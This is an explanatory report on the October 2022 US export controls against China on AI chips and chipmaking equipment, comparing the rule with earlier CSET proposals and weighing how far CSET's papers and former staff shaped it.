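# CSET's influence on the October 2022 US chip export controls against China

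## What the October 2022 rule restricted, and what CSET is

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as the A100 from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the restrictions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had published proposals for such controls since 2019, and several former CSET staff had gone to work in the White House by the time the rule appeared. People disagree about how much CSET had to do with the rule and, separately, about whether the rule has worked.

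CSET opened in early 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided the founding grant of $55 million over five years and filed it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Georgetown University promised nonpartisan analysis for policymakers and academics in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. CSET later announced an agreement with the same funder that took the total above $100 million, and the source of the money has since become a subject of dispute. CSET publishes policy briefs and data analyses, and its researchers testify to Congress. One of its writers on chips was Saif Khan, a technology lawyer with two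 physics degrees. His papers, collected in CSET's *Saif Khan*, describe the leverage the United States and its allies hold over the supply of advanced chips.

Khan later became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy, according to his biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. Ben Buchanan, a CSET senior fellow, held the same title and worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) reports that Matheny held three posts at once in the Biden White House, including NSC coordinator for technology.

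### From design to finished chip

To make an AI chip, engineers at Nvidia or its American rival AMD first lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software, because nobody could arrange tens of billions of transistors without it. The three companies that lead the market for this software all have their headquarters in the United States, though the German group Siemens owns one of them.

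Nvidia and AMD then send the finished design to a fab, a factory that makes chips. For the most advanced chips, the fab is usually in Taiwan. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note in a journal of the American Society of International Law, outlines how a fab makes chips. The fab coats a thin disc of silicon (the wafer), exposes it to ultraviolet light that carries a circuit pattern, and etches the pattern into the surface to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Printing the pattern with light is called lithography. The whole process can run to thousands of steps and take two months, after which the fab cuts the wafer into individual chips. Chipmakers call each generation of this technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced generations.

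Chipmaking equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A single machine can cost $5–10 million, and the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, can cost nearly $400 million. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other essential equipment, and American firms dominate many of the remaining categories.

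The United States makes none of the most advanced chips, but its export controls have force because no advanced fab anywhere can run without American technology. A chokepoint is an input that China needs for advanced chips and can buy only from the United States and its allies. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies four: AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. The rule, issued the same month, covers all four.

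### The chip threshold

Legally, an export control is a requirement to get a licence before selling something abroad. BIS can apply the requirement to a product, a buyer or a use, and its October 2022 rule applied it to all three.

For AI chips it wrote a technical definition. Under the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needs a licence for China if it reaches two limits together. The first concerns how fast the chip calculates:

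score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The first limit is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by their bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is roughly the same whichever length a manufacturer chooses to advertise. BIS gives two examples that score exactly 4,800, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. The second limit is 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for the data a chip exchanges with other chips, excluding its working memory, added up across all connections in both directions.

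Nvidia's A100 shows how the test works. In the chip's data sheet, Nvidia (2021) lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It lists 624 trillion at 8 bits, which gives the same score. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific work requires, the best figure is 19.5 trillion, for a score of only 1,248, but BIS counts the highest score a chip can reach. BIS excludes the data sheet's other 16-bit figure, which is twice as large because it relies on skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity"). For data exchange, Nvidia's own link between chips runs at 600 GB/s, and a standard connection to the rest of the computer adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 664 GB/s.

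The A100 crosses both limits. It exceeds the first by 4 per cent, and its main link alone exactly matches the second. BIS very likely chose these numbers with the A100 in mind.

AI developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to pass results to one another constantly. A video game console also needs a powerful processor, but only one. By CSIS's reading, the second limit, on connection speed, let the White House restrict chips meant for data centres without restricting consumer hardware. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the requirement by slowing the connections while keeping all the computing power. BIS tightened the test in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell below the threshold.

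Less powerful chips can also need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. At Nvidia's advertised 64-bit speed, a little over 5,100 A100s would reach 100 petaflops.

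### Fabs, equipment and people

Denying China foreign AI chips would achieve little for long if Chinese fabs could make their own, and a large part of the rule deals with those fabs. BIS requires a licence for any item under its authority, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help develop or produce chips at a fab in China that makes one of the following:

- logic chips (the kind that compute) at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it;
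- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and drives, with 128 or more layers.

A seller who does not know what a Chinese fab produces still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment and materials. The cut-offs covered chips that Chinese companies were already well able to make. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, had a 14 nm line, and the memory maker YMTC was producing NAND at or above the limit. For those factories, the controls covered even older and simpler equipment that other Chinese fabs could still buy, and CSIS concluded that the US government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business.

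Separately, BIS added a list of machines that need a licence to be shipped anywhere in China. All eleven entries describe deposition equipment, which lays down very thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. The new list does not include lithography machines, although the Dutch government, under American pressure, had blocked sales of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019. BIS also required licences for items used to develop or build chipmaking equipment inside China, to keep Chinese toolmakers from using American parts to build replacements for the restricted machines.

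The rule also restricted the work of "US persons", both individuals and companies, who already needed a licence under existing law to support foreign weapons programmes. BIS gave notice that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as such support, even if nobody could tell where its chips would end up. The notice covers shipping goods to the fab, arranging the shipment and servicing the machines, and it applies even to goods that US export controls do not otherwise cover. An American engineer could no longer repair a wholly Japanese machine at a Chinese fab above the cut-offs without permission. Fabs depend on their suppliers' engineers for advice and repairs long after delivery, so the restriction affected them immediately. Numerous American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according to *The United States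 Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

### Foreign goods and licences

Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would not have covered them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the threshold and asks a Taiwanese fab to make it, the chip can fall under US law because the fab uses American machines or the designer used American software. If it does, the fab needs a licence from BIS to ship it to China.

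BIS had used the same provision against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it wrote one version for advanced chips, another for supercomputers, and a third for 28 named Chinese organisations, including the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. The controls on those 28 organisations cover a much wider range of foreign-made goods than AI chips.

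The provision applies only where some American technology is involved, so Dutch and Japanese companies could in principle build equipment without any and sell it to China freely. BIS had briefed allied governments beforehand, but it acted alone. It wrote into the rule that it would replace these controls if an international export control regime adopted its own.

For most of these goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial, under which it refuses licence applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. It made an exception for chipmaking goods going to fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS decides those applications case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and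 Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the BIS press release of October 7, distinguishes fabs owned by Chinese entities from those owned by multinationals. TSMC of Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, which all had operations in China, soon received one-year licences.

The buyers of AI chips got no such exception. Even an American company running a data centre in China faced the presumption of denial.

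### The stated purpose and the wider aim

The official reasons for the rule are military modernisation and surveillance. In it, BIS says China uses advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, run autonomous military systems, and monitor and track its own citizens. BIS justifies controlling the whole country, without claiming that every Chinese buyer does these things, by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces, which makes it hard to tell military customers from commercial ones.

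In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building supercomputers with the newest Xeons, which it obtained through shell companies. CSIS considers this a main reason why the Biden administration gave up trying to separate military from civilian customers.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a broader aim in a speech on September 16, three weeks before the rule (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also cited that year's technology restrictions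 on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in the field.

Sullivan's aim explains the rule's design better than the military purpose alone does. The October 2022 rule set fixed numerical limits, whereas a sliding scale would let China buy better chips and machines as the technology advanced. As long as BIS leaves the limits unchanged, each new generation of American chips widens the gap between the best chips that exist and the best that China may buy.

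## What CSET recommended before 2022, compared with the rule

CSET's early papers on chip controls dealt mostly with chipmaking machines and advised against a general ban on selling chips to China.

### Machines before chips

Saif Khan began the series in December 2019 with a short memo, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, which identified lithography as the main chokepoint. Khan considered both ASML's EUV machines and the next most advanced kind, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell ArF immersion machines, which fabs use for nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. If China lost access to both kinds, and to advanced American and Japanese equipment for other steps, Khan expected Chinese fabs to fall back eventually to the 90 nm node at best. Leading AI chips typically need 16 nm or smaller.

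Exporters already needed a licence to sell these lithography machines to China, but officials often granted it. Khan suggested in an endnote that they switch to "presumptive denial", the policy they already applied to Huawei. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other equipment instead. Khan did not quite recommend any of this. The leading toolmakers earned 15 to 30 per cent of their revenue in China, some might move operations abroad, and China might retaliate. Khan planned to weigh these risks in a later paper.

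Two months later, Carrick Flynn's CSET paper *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explained why equipment should come first. Flynn considered each thing a government might restrict to slow another country's AI. Controls on general-purpose AI software would fail because companies give most of it away online. Chipmaking machines are huge, rare and hard to copy or smuggle. Flynn thought controls on AI chips could work, but only after controls on the machines, because a country that could still buy the machines would respond by making its own chips. Flynn's example was the TaihuLight supercomputer, which Chinese engineers built with a locally designed processor after the United States stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors. It was the fastest in the world for two years.

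All of this assumes that worse chips are a poor substitute for the best ones. Khan and Alexander Mann defended that assumption in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a CSET report of April 2020. AI chips do many identical calculations at once and handle numbers at low precision, which takes fewer transistors. This makes them tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors for AI work. Older AI chips have larger transistors that use more electricity, and over time the extra electricity costs more than the buyer saves on the purchase price. Khan and Mann estimated that using older chips would cost at least ten times as much overall as using current ones. Training a leading system already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2020, so most companies could not afford a tenfold increase, though it would not necessarily stop a government willing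 to pay for a few military systems.

In the same month, Khan and Flynn (2020) turned the analysis into a proposal, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which CSET published jointly with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to apply a presumption of denial to export licence applications for lithography machines capable of 45 nm and below, and for other equipment whose supply these countries and their allies dominate. They estimated that China's share of the world's fab capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if measured by the number of transistors produced, which gives more weight to advanced fabs.

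The estimate depends on Chinese fabs being unable to maintain the machines they already have. Khan and Flynn had one good precedent. In 2018 the United States restricted sales to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was equipping a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch suppliers immediately withdrew their support staff, and the company halted operations. But Fujian Jinhua was still bringing its machines into service, and an established fab with experienced engineers might last much longer.

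Khan and Flynn still wanted China to be able to buy foreign chips for peaceful commercial purposes, but not for its military or surveillance agencies. If Chinese companies could buy good chips abroad, they would have less reason to buy from Chinese fabs.

### The January 2021 brief

Khan set out the full programme in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which CSET published in January 2021, the month President Biden took office. The main aim was to keep China dependent on imported chips, so that the United States and its allies could refuse to supply Chinese buyers who would use them for weapons or repression. A second aim was to keep advanced chip production in friendly countries.

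Khan arranged the possible controls in a decision tree with three goals. Governments would first try to slow the building of fabs in China. The simplest way was to restrict lithography machines alone, which required cooperation only from the Netherlands and Japan. If the Dutch would not join, the United States, Japan and others could restrict other machines instead, and if everyone joined, they could restrict lithography and the other machines together. Governments could also withhold supplies that a fab uses up and has to keep buying, namely photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer). American companies could stop adapting their design software to the manufacturing processes of advanced Chinese fabs, so that nobody could design chips for those fabs to make.

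If these controls proved politically impossible or did not work, governments would try to slow Chinese chip design by restricting design software and licensed chip designs. Khan treated this as a backup because it would hurt American software firms and Chinese companies could pirate the software. Governments would move to the last goal, controlling China's access to finished chips, only after one of these efforts had succeeded, because until then refusing to sell chips would mostly create customers for Chinese producers.

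Khan also had to decide how advanced a Chinese fab should be before the controls applied to it. He compared four cut-offs:

| Nodes covered | Equipment at stake | Cost of chips outside the cut-off, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese equipment purchases covered, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Mostly ArF immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
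| 28 nm and below | ArF immersion lithography, tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | EUV lithography | Less than 2 times | $0 | Effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

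The 16 nm cut-off is closest to the eventual rule. Khan projected that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, with 8.2 per cent, or about $1.1 billion, going to nodes of 16 nm and below. The share for nodes of 28 nm and below would be 56.4 per cent. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 94 per cent of the equipment, with a gross margin of about 45 per cent. Assuming two years of depressed sales, Khan calculated that these firms would lose $920 million in margin with a cut-off at 16 nm and $6.3 billion with one at 28 nm. He proposed research funding of the same amount to compensate the companies and persuade allied governments to join.

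Setting the cut-off at 16 nm rather than 28 nm reduced the toolmakers' losses by about 85 per cent. But it let Chinese fabs make chips that cost five times as much as 5 nm chips for the same work, whereas a 28 nm cut-off would have limited them to chips that cost 13 times as much. The 16 nm cut-off also covered fabs that China had barely begun to build. In early 2020, SMIC earned only 1.3 per cent of its revenue from 14 nm chips, and Chinese toolmakers were not yet making a comprehensive effort to replace foreign machines at that level.

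Khan considered several cut-offs for the controls but did not settle on one. He called 45 nm the boldest option, described 28 nm and 16 nm as "more sustainably effective", and treated 5 nm as a fallback. Elsewhere in the brief, he described a 16 nm cut-off as a mild version of the controls that the United States might offer if China gave up its chip subsidies.

### What the Chinese military was buying

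Khan's plan for finished chips required governments to tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones. *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 paper by other CSET researchers, presented evidence that governments could not do this. The researchers examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia and Intel. They found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

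Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from any government. The Chinese military bought through intermediaries, and none of the seven intermediaries the researchers identified was on an American list of restricted buyers. The military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips freely.

Ninety-seven chips is a small number, since developers train large models on thousands. The records covered only one year and the purchases that the military chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how much computing power it had. They are better evidence of how the military bought chips. If military buyers could openly order American chips through unlisted dealers, restrictions on named buyers were not stopping them.

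The researchers proposed controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, regardless of the buyer. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author, told FedScoop that this would give BIS "much more latitude to act at its own initiative". This was the closest CSET had come to proposing the chip threshold that BIS announced four months later. But the researchers wanted allies to take part, especially Taiwan and South Korea, and in CSET's summary of the study they rejected an embargo on chip exports to China as too extreme. The BIS rule fell between their proposal and an embargo. It let China keep buying chips below the threshold, with a presumption that license applications for chips above it would be denied.

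### Where the brief and the rule agree

CSET's earlier recommendations match the rule most closely on Chinese fabs. Khan had noticed that many machines other than lithography tools work at several nodes, which makes it hard to set a cut-off by machine. He suggested setting it by destination. Officials would refuse licences for equipment going to fabs at 16 nm or below and grant them for less advanced fabs. BIS did much the same for logic chips in October 2022, with a limit at 16 or 14 nm and a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs. It also set limits for memory chips, which Khan's table does not treat separately.

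BIS also closed a gap that Khan had described in an endnote. When the government restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below. Almost no American equipment met that description, because nearly all of it also worked at 14 nm. The October 2022 rule set the cut-off at 16 or 14 nm and covered any item, so equipment was no longer excluded because it also worked at 14 nm.

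Both documents accommodate foreign-owned fabs in China. Khan suggested exempting existing fabs owned by American and allied companies if they obeyed the controls on chips, while restricting new ones. BIS was a little stricter, since it required a licence and decided each application separately. Khan and Flynn estimated in 2020 that, with such an exemption and their 45 nm cut-off, fabs in China would keep 3.3 per cent of the world's capacity, measured by transistors, compared with 6.1 per cent without any controls.

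Khan also wanted to restrict technical data to stop foreign companies from repairing machines that Chinese fabs already owned. BIS went further and directly restricted the work of American engineers.

The rule resembles CSET's proposals less closely on lithography than it first appears to. Every CSET proposal for equipment centred on lithography, but the machines on BIS's new list were all for deposition. The United States made no advanced lithography machines, so a unilateral US rule had to rely on other equipment. Khan had planned for a Dutch refusal, but the main tools he suggested controlling in that case were for etching, ion implantation and inspection, and he had expected Japan to take part. Advanced deposition equipment appears only in the longer list in his appendix.

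### Where they part

Khan wanted the United States and its allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese government gave its own industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. A broad ban would reduce American companies' revenue and send their customers to Chinese competitors. He would have refused chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military. BIS required a licence for every buyer in China, including commercial ones.

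Khan and Flynn also wanted to restrict equipment first and wait until Chinese fabs had fallen behind before restricting chips more widely. BIS restricted both on the same day. If the equipment controls worked, Chinese companies would have little chance to replace the missing chips, but if they failed, BIS would have created the protected market that Flynn had warned about. Flynn and CSIS drew opposite lessons from the earlier ban on Intel's Xeons. Flynn thought it showed that China was learning to make its own processors, while CSIS focused on a military university that kept buying American ones through shell companies.

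Khan did propose that governments require sellers of AI chips to report their buyers, then apply narrow controls to anyone who used the chips for military purposes or developed AI unsafely. In the endnotes, he suggested identifying the chips by their non-planar transistors or by a level of performance that only server chips reach. BIS's threshold is similar to the second option, though Khan gave no figures and did not mention the speed of connections between chips. BIS also used its threshold for a much wider purpose than Khan proposed.

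The other large difference is that BIS began without allies, which CSET researchers had advised against. Khan wrote that the controls should be applied by all the producing countries together "or should not be applied" at all, because if the United States acted alone, China could buy from America's competitors. He cited American controls on satellites, which had forced American firms to refuse business that foreign manufacturers then took. *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a CSET brief from earlier in 2022, still advised the government to avoid unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and warned that American toolmakers might move more production overseas. Applied Materials, one of the largest, already did half its manufacturing in Singapore.

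Khan had made one exception, for AI chips, which weakens the contrast. He called unilateral use of the foreign direct product rule the "simplest and most powerful" option, but he still preferred an agreement with allies. He wanted the provision kept for serious risks or used to bargain for allies' cooperation. BIS made the provision a central part of the October 2022 rule.

BIS also acted sooner on design software than Khan proposed. Khan would have restricted its sale to Chinese chip designers only if the controls on fabs failed. BIS controlled powerful AI chips made abroad with American design software from the start. This resembles one of Khan's methods for controlling finished chips. It also avoids the piracy problem, because pirated design software is of little use if no advanced fab will make the chip.

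The October 2022 rule did not include Khan's proposal that governments vet large purchases of cloud computing. He had warned that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. BIS did not restrict such access until November 2026, when it began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

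### What the likeness can show

Much of the rule's approach to fabs was in print 21 months before BIS adopted it. Officials could have found a workable cut-off in Khan's table, with its costs already calculated.

But several of the shared features did not originate with CSET. Khan took presumptive denial from the government's treatment of Huawei, and BIS had used the foreign direct product rule against the same company in 2020. The 16 nm threshold follows a change in the technology, since most large chipmakers adopted non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm, and an engineer at BIS could have chosen it independently. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) also urged the government to replace unilateral controls with plurilateral ones, which the few producing countries would adopt together. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies,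 made a similar proposal in November 2020.

The more specific matches are stronger evidence of CSET's influence, because fewer people would have thought of sorting licences by the node of the receiving fab or noticed that the SMIC restriction covered almost no equipment. But BIS officials had handled the SMIC case themselves and could have learned the same lesson from it.

The disagreements do not rule out influence either. An official could accept Khan's account of where China was vulnerable and reject his advice to keep selling it chips. Khan could also have changed his mind after he joined the government. Finding out requires looking at who worked on the rule and what they have said about it.

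## How far CSET's papers and former staff shaped the rule

Most of what is publicly known about how the Biden administration reached its decision comes from two sets of interviews. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, for a September 2025 article. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a study of the administration's China policy. Carnegie warns that some of them may have exaggerated their own importance. The study's acknowledgements name Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET scholar whose own role is disputed.

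### From Huawei to October 7

The first Trump administration had already tried out the legal tools. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American goods. This hurt Huawei far less than officials had promised. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told The Wire China that suppliers treated goods they shipped from outside the United States as beyond the reach of US law. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to cover those goods, which allowed it to stop TSMC from selling chips to Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to block exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

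According to The Wire China, Biden's incoming staff had instructions during the transition to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling those chips to China too. CSET's papers had also prioritized controls on chipmaking equipment over controls on chips.

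In the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology directorate set out its approach in an internal strategy paper. The cabinet-level Principals Committee, which considers security policy before it reaches the president, approved the paper. Carnegie reports that an initial plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. At a Christmas party that year, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The following February, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against it.

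Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but BIS did not publish them until October. Agencies were still arguing over how far to go, and talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, the successor to the A100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On August 2, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island and sending warships and aircraft. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, and another told Carnegie that it "enabled us to pull the trigger". The crisis helps explain why the administration moved in August, but the plan was at least seven months old by then.

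On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. According to CSIS, the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD first became public on September 1. On September 16 Sullivan gave his speech on maximising the American lead, and BIS announced the general rule on October 7.

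### The case that CSET was decisive

Former CSET staff held several of the posts that did this work. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Matheny oversaw technology policy for both the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), so he left about four months before the rule appeared. While there he hired Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Khan was still publishing at CSET in January 2021, but according to The Wire China, he had joined the administration by the end of that year and helped design the controls.

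Carnegie describes the NSC's technology directorate as a central driver of the policy. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls and secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

Buchanan gives a similar account in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025. He says that a small group, including Chhabra and Khan, arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. In one meeting, a colleague answered his argument by saying that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the government dealt in practice. Buchanan agrees that the theory was the easy part, because he and others had written about it in 2019 and 2020, and says they spent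 the next two years getting the government to act on it.

Few senior officials were thinking about AI at the time. The White House was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, the month after the rule. Without a group that already cared about AI chips, it is hard to see who would have put them on the agenda in 2021.

Outsiders also credit CSET with influence. Allen considered CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, the two most influential institutions outside government in working out possible policies. In *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024), Ansgar Baums, who opposes the controls, traces the idea of chokepoints to Flynn and Khan's 2020 papers.

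Allen was comparing outside institutions with one another, so his judgement doesn't show how much any of them mattered next to the officials who made the decision. Baums says only that he knows of no earlier source. The practice was older than the papers, since the United States had cut Fujian Jinhua off from American equipment in 2018, before CSET existed.

### Other causes

The most obvious alternative source for the policy is NSCAI. Its 2021 report to Congress recommended export controls on China and, according to Baums, identified chipmaking equipment as the best chokepoint. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, then joined the NSC and worked with Chhabra to identify the chokepoints and the legal means of controlling them. The Wire China groups McGuire with the CSET alumni, but Carnegie says he came to the commission from the State Department. McGuire told The Wire China that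 the commission had identified the chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown how to use it.

NSCAI was not wholly independent of CSET, however. Matheny served on the commission while he ran CSET, and CSET published its main papers on chipmaking equipment before the commission issued its final report. But McGuire would probably have made the same case inside the government even if CSET had never existed, and he would have had a report to Congress to support it.

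The Pentagon had its own reasons to deny China the most advanced processors, and its officials' worry that the Chinese military was catching up made this more urgent. The State and Energy departments also sided with the NSC. The Treasury, the US Trade Representative and the Commerce Department, which would have to issue the rule, were on the other side. Everyone accepted that some controls were necessary, according to Carnegie, but they disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work.

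The Treasury objected most strongly. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They expected China to catch up anyway and thought cutting it off would speed up the growth of its own chip industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward their view.

On finished chips, this was close to Khan and Flynn's 2020 argument for letting Chinese companies keep buying them abroad. A year later, the directorate that Khan joined was arguing against a similar position. The NSC staff could still use CSET's work on equipment, which suggested that China would struggle to replace the machines it lost. But an official looking for arguments against a broad chip ban could have found them in CSET's papers.

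The change most likely came from a new view of computing power. In 2020 researchers led by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published work on "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. Buchanan calls that work probably the strongest technical signal of the period. The NSC staff concluded that small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. They also expected that China could soon match a cluster of advanced chips by linking enough older ones, so staying a couple of generations ahead would no longer be enough. Khan and Mann had assumed nearly the opposite in April 2020, arguing that the cost of running older chips would deter most companies from using them.

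CSET's researchers did not all think alike, either. Buchanan says that his own view was "always maximalist", which Khan's papers were not.

The staff needed their superiors' approval to act on their views. Buchanan says that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" and heard them out when few others were interested. Biden told his team to keep the controls narrow, using phrases such as "use a scalpel", and eventually sided with the NSC. He thought it common sense that the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives. A president with closer ties to the chip companies, or a national security adviser less interested in technology, might have shelved the plan.

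### How BIS and CSET describe it

BIS presented the rule as its own work. In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a transcript from the Center for a New American Security, Estevez, the head of BIS, called the rule "business as usual" and part of a review of China policy that he had announced in July 2022. The bureau's press announcement, which the American Economic Association (2022) reposted, gives the same history. But the White House had a plan by late 2021, so the rule cannot have originated in a review announced the following July.

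BIS may have contributed more to the details. Estevez said only American companies made the eleven or so machines on the new list, so Khan's main objection to acting alone did not yet apply to them. He expected to reach an agreement with allies before foreign companies could develop alternatives. He called the rule a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would accept costs of its own.

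The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not name CSET or any other think tank in its explanation of the rule. It cites its own earlier notices and an April 2021 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The omission is only weak evidence against CSET's influence. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, so it had no outside submissions to answer. It also had to justify the controls by China's conduct, regardless of who first proposed them.

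In its letter to supporters about 2022, CSET says only that it "actively contributed to export control discussions". It claims more credit for other policies, noting that it had recommended the immigration changes of January 2022 as early as 2019 and 2020, and that the Federal Communications Commission cited one of its reports when banning sales of certain communications equipment.

The letter highlights two publications on export controls, a May 2022 proposal for a new multilateral system and a July study of how unilateral restrictions had harmed the American satellite industry. CSET was thus still publishing evidence against unilateral controls in the months before BIS imposed them, while its former staff were helping to prepare the rule. CSET may have had reasons to be discreet about former colleagues in government, but its publications that year did not argue for the policy those colleagues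 were preparing.

### Would a similar rule have come without CSET?

The new controls on chipmaking equipment would probably have happened without CSET. The Trump administration had already restricted sales to SMIC and pressed the Dutch over EUV machines, NSCAI had recommended going further, and the Pentagon wanted to hold China back. But the controls might have been less well designed without Khan's work on the gap in the SMIC restriction.

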